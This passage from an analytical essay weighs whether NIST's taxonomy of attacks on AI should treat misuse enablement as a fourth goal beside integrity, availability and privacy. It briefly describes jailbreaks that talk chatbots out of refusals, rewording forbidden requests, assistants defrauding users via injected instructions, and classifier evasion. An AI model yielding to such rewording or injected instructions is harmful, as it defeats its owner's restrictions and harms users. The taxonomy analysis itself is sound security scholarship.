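That table is suspiciously neat, since it gives every attack exactly one goal. It lists availability for none of them, although Barreno and colleagues had shown in their spam experiments that poisoned training data can make a filter unusable. The survey's main classification sorts attacks by whether they go from data or a model to data or a model. It defines jailbreaks as data-to-model attacks, but a later comparison includes jailbreak success among the measures for data-to-data attacks. Keeping three goals evidently doesn't guarantee that attacks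 are sorted consistently.

### The case for a real extension

Supporters of the fourth goal can point to how privacy joined the list. Researchers added it because they knew of attacks that integrity and availability didn't describe, and NIST added abuse for the same reason. If adding privacy was legitimate, it is hard to see why the list should have been complete in 2011. Howard and Longstaff had found that three categories of attack result were too few for ordinary computers, and Neumann and Parker had needed a category for indirect abuse before the web existed.

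The fourth goal also targets a property that can fail on its own, as we would expect of any separate property. Suppose an update leaves a chatbot's accuracy, uptime and protection of customers' data unchanged, but lets anyone talk it out of its refusals. The owner has lost something that an incident report covering only accuracy, uptime and leaks would not record.

The broad view of integrity covers this loss, but it puts four of the seven cases in the table under integrity, including both the assistant that defrauds its user and the model that gives its user weapons instructions. These two failures have different victims and call for different responses. The defrauded user needs an assistant that ignores strangers' instructions, while the maker of the other model may need to ban the user. A category that includes both without distinguishing them fails Howard and Longstaff's test of usefulness.

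Supporters can defend the fourth category without defending every detail of NIST's wording. They can pair misuse enablement with the property that a model's restrictions hold, as STRIDE pairs its threats with properties, and add a rule for attacks that fit more than one category. The resulting taxonomy would be no more irregular than many that security teams routinely use. For example, the European scheme behind Trusted Introducer's taxonomy has a class for abusive content, such as spam and harassment, alongside classes for intrusions and lost availability. It mixes what attackers do with what systems lose, and response teams have found it workable for years.

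### The case for a patch

Critics can answer that NIST's 2025 definition dropped the only cases in the 2024 definition that the triad clearly failed to cover. The permissive image model and the unrestricted phishing model harm outsiders without any failure of integrity, availability or privacy. If NIST had discovered a new kind of goal, it would be strange for the 2025 edition to exclude the clearest examples.

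NIST already classifies the attacks that the 2025 definition does cover as integrity attacks when the target is a classifier. For example, a face-search service might refuse to search for children. A user could alter a child's photograph so that the service classifies the face as an adult's and runs the search. NIST's taxonomy for predictive AI calls this evasion, a standard integrity attack. If a user instead rewords a forbidden request so that a chatbot treats it as harmless, the taxonomy for generative AI calls it misuse enablement. Both users disguise an input to get past a restriction on what the service will do for them, and the attacks fall into different categories only because one system classifies inputs and the other generates text.

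The claim that the fourth goal is specific to generative AI also fails under the 2024 wording. In an example from Siva Kumar and colleagues, an attacker uses an online photo service to solve CAPTCHAs, which repurposes the intended use of an image classifier. By 2025, NIST had softened its wording in one passage, calling the goal "especially relevant" to generative AI, but it still called the goal specific to generative AI in another and left it out of the half on predictive AI.

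Critics can also explain why the category has been so hard to define. The triad records what failed, whereas the fourth goal was meant to record who was harmed or what the attacker wanted, so it doesn't belong in the same list. Barreno and colleagues already had separate axes for how an attacker influences a system and how specific the attack is, and Howard and Longstaff's scheme had seven columns. The natural way to extend either scheme would have been to add an axis for the victim, as the grid does, and leave the goals unchanged.

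An extra axis would take more work than an extra category, because an analyst would have to fill it in for every attack, not only for jailbreaks. It would also give more information about attacks that don't involve forbidden content. NIST's index currently puts privacy violations that expose a company's model weights under the same heading as those that expose a stranger's telephone number, although the first kind harms the company and the second harms a person who may have no connection to it.
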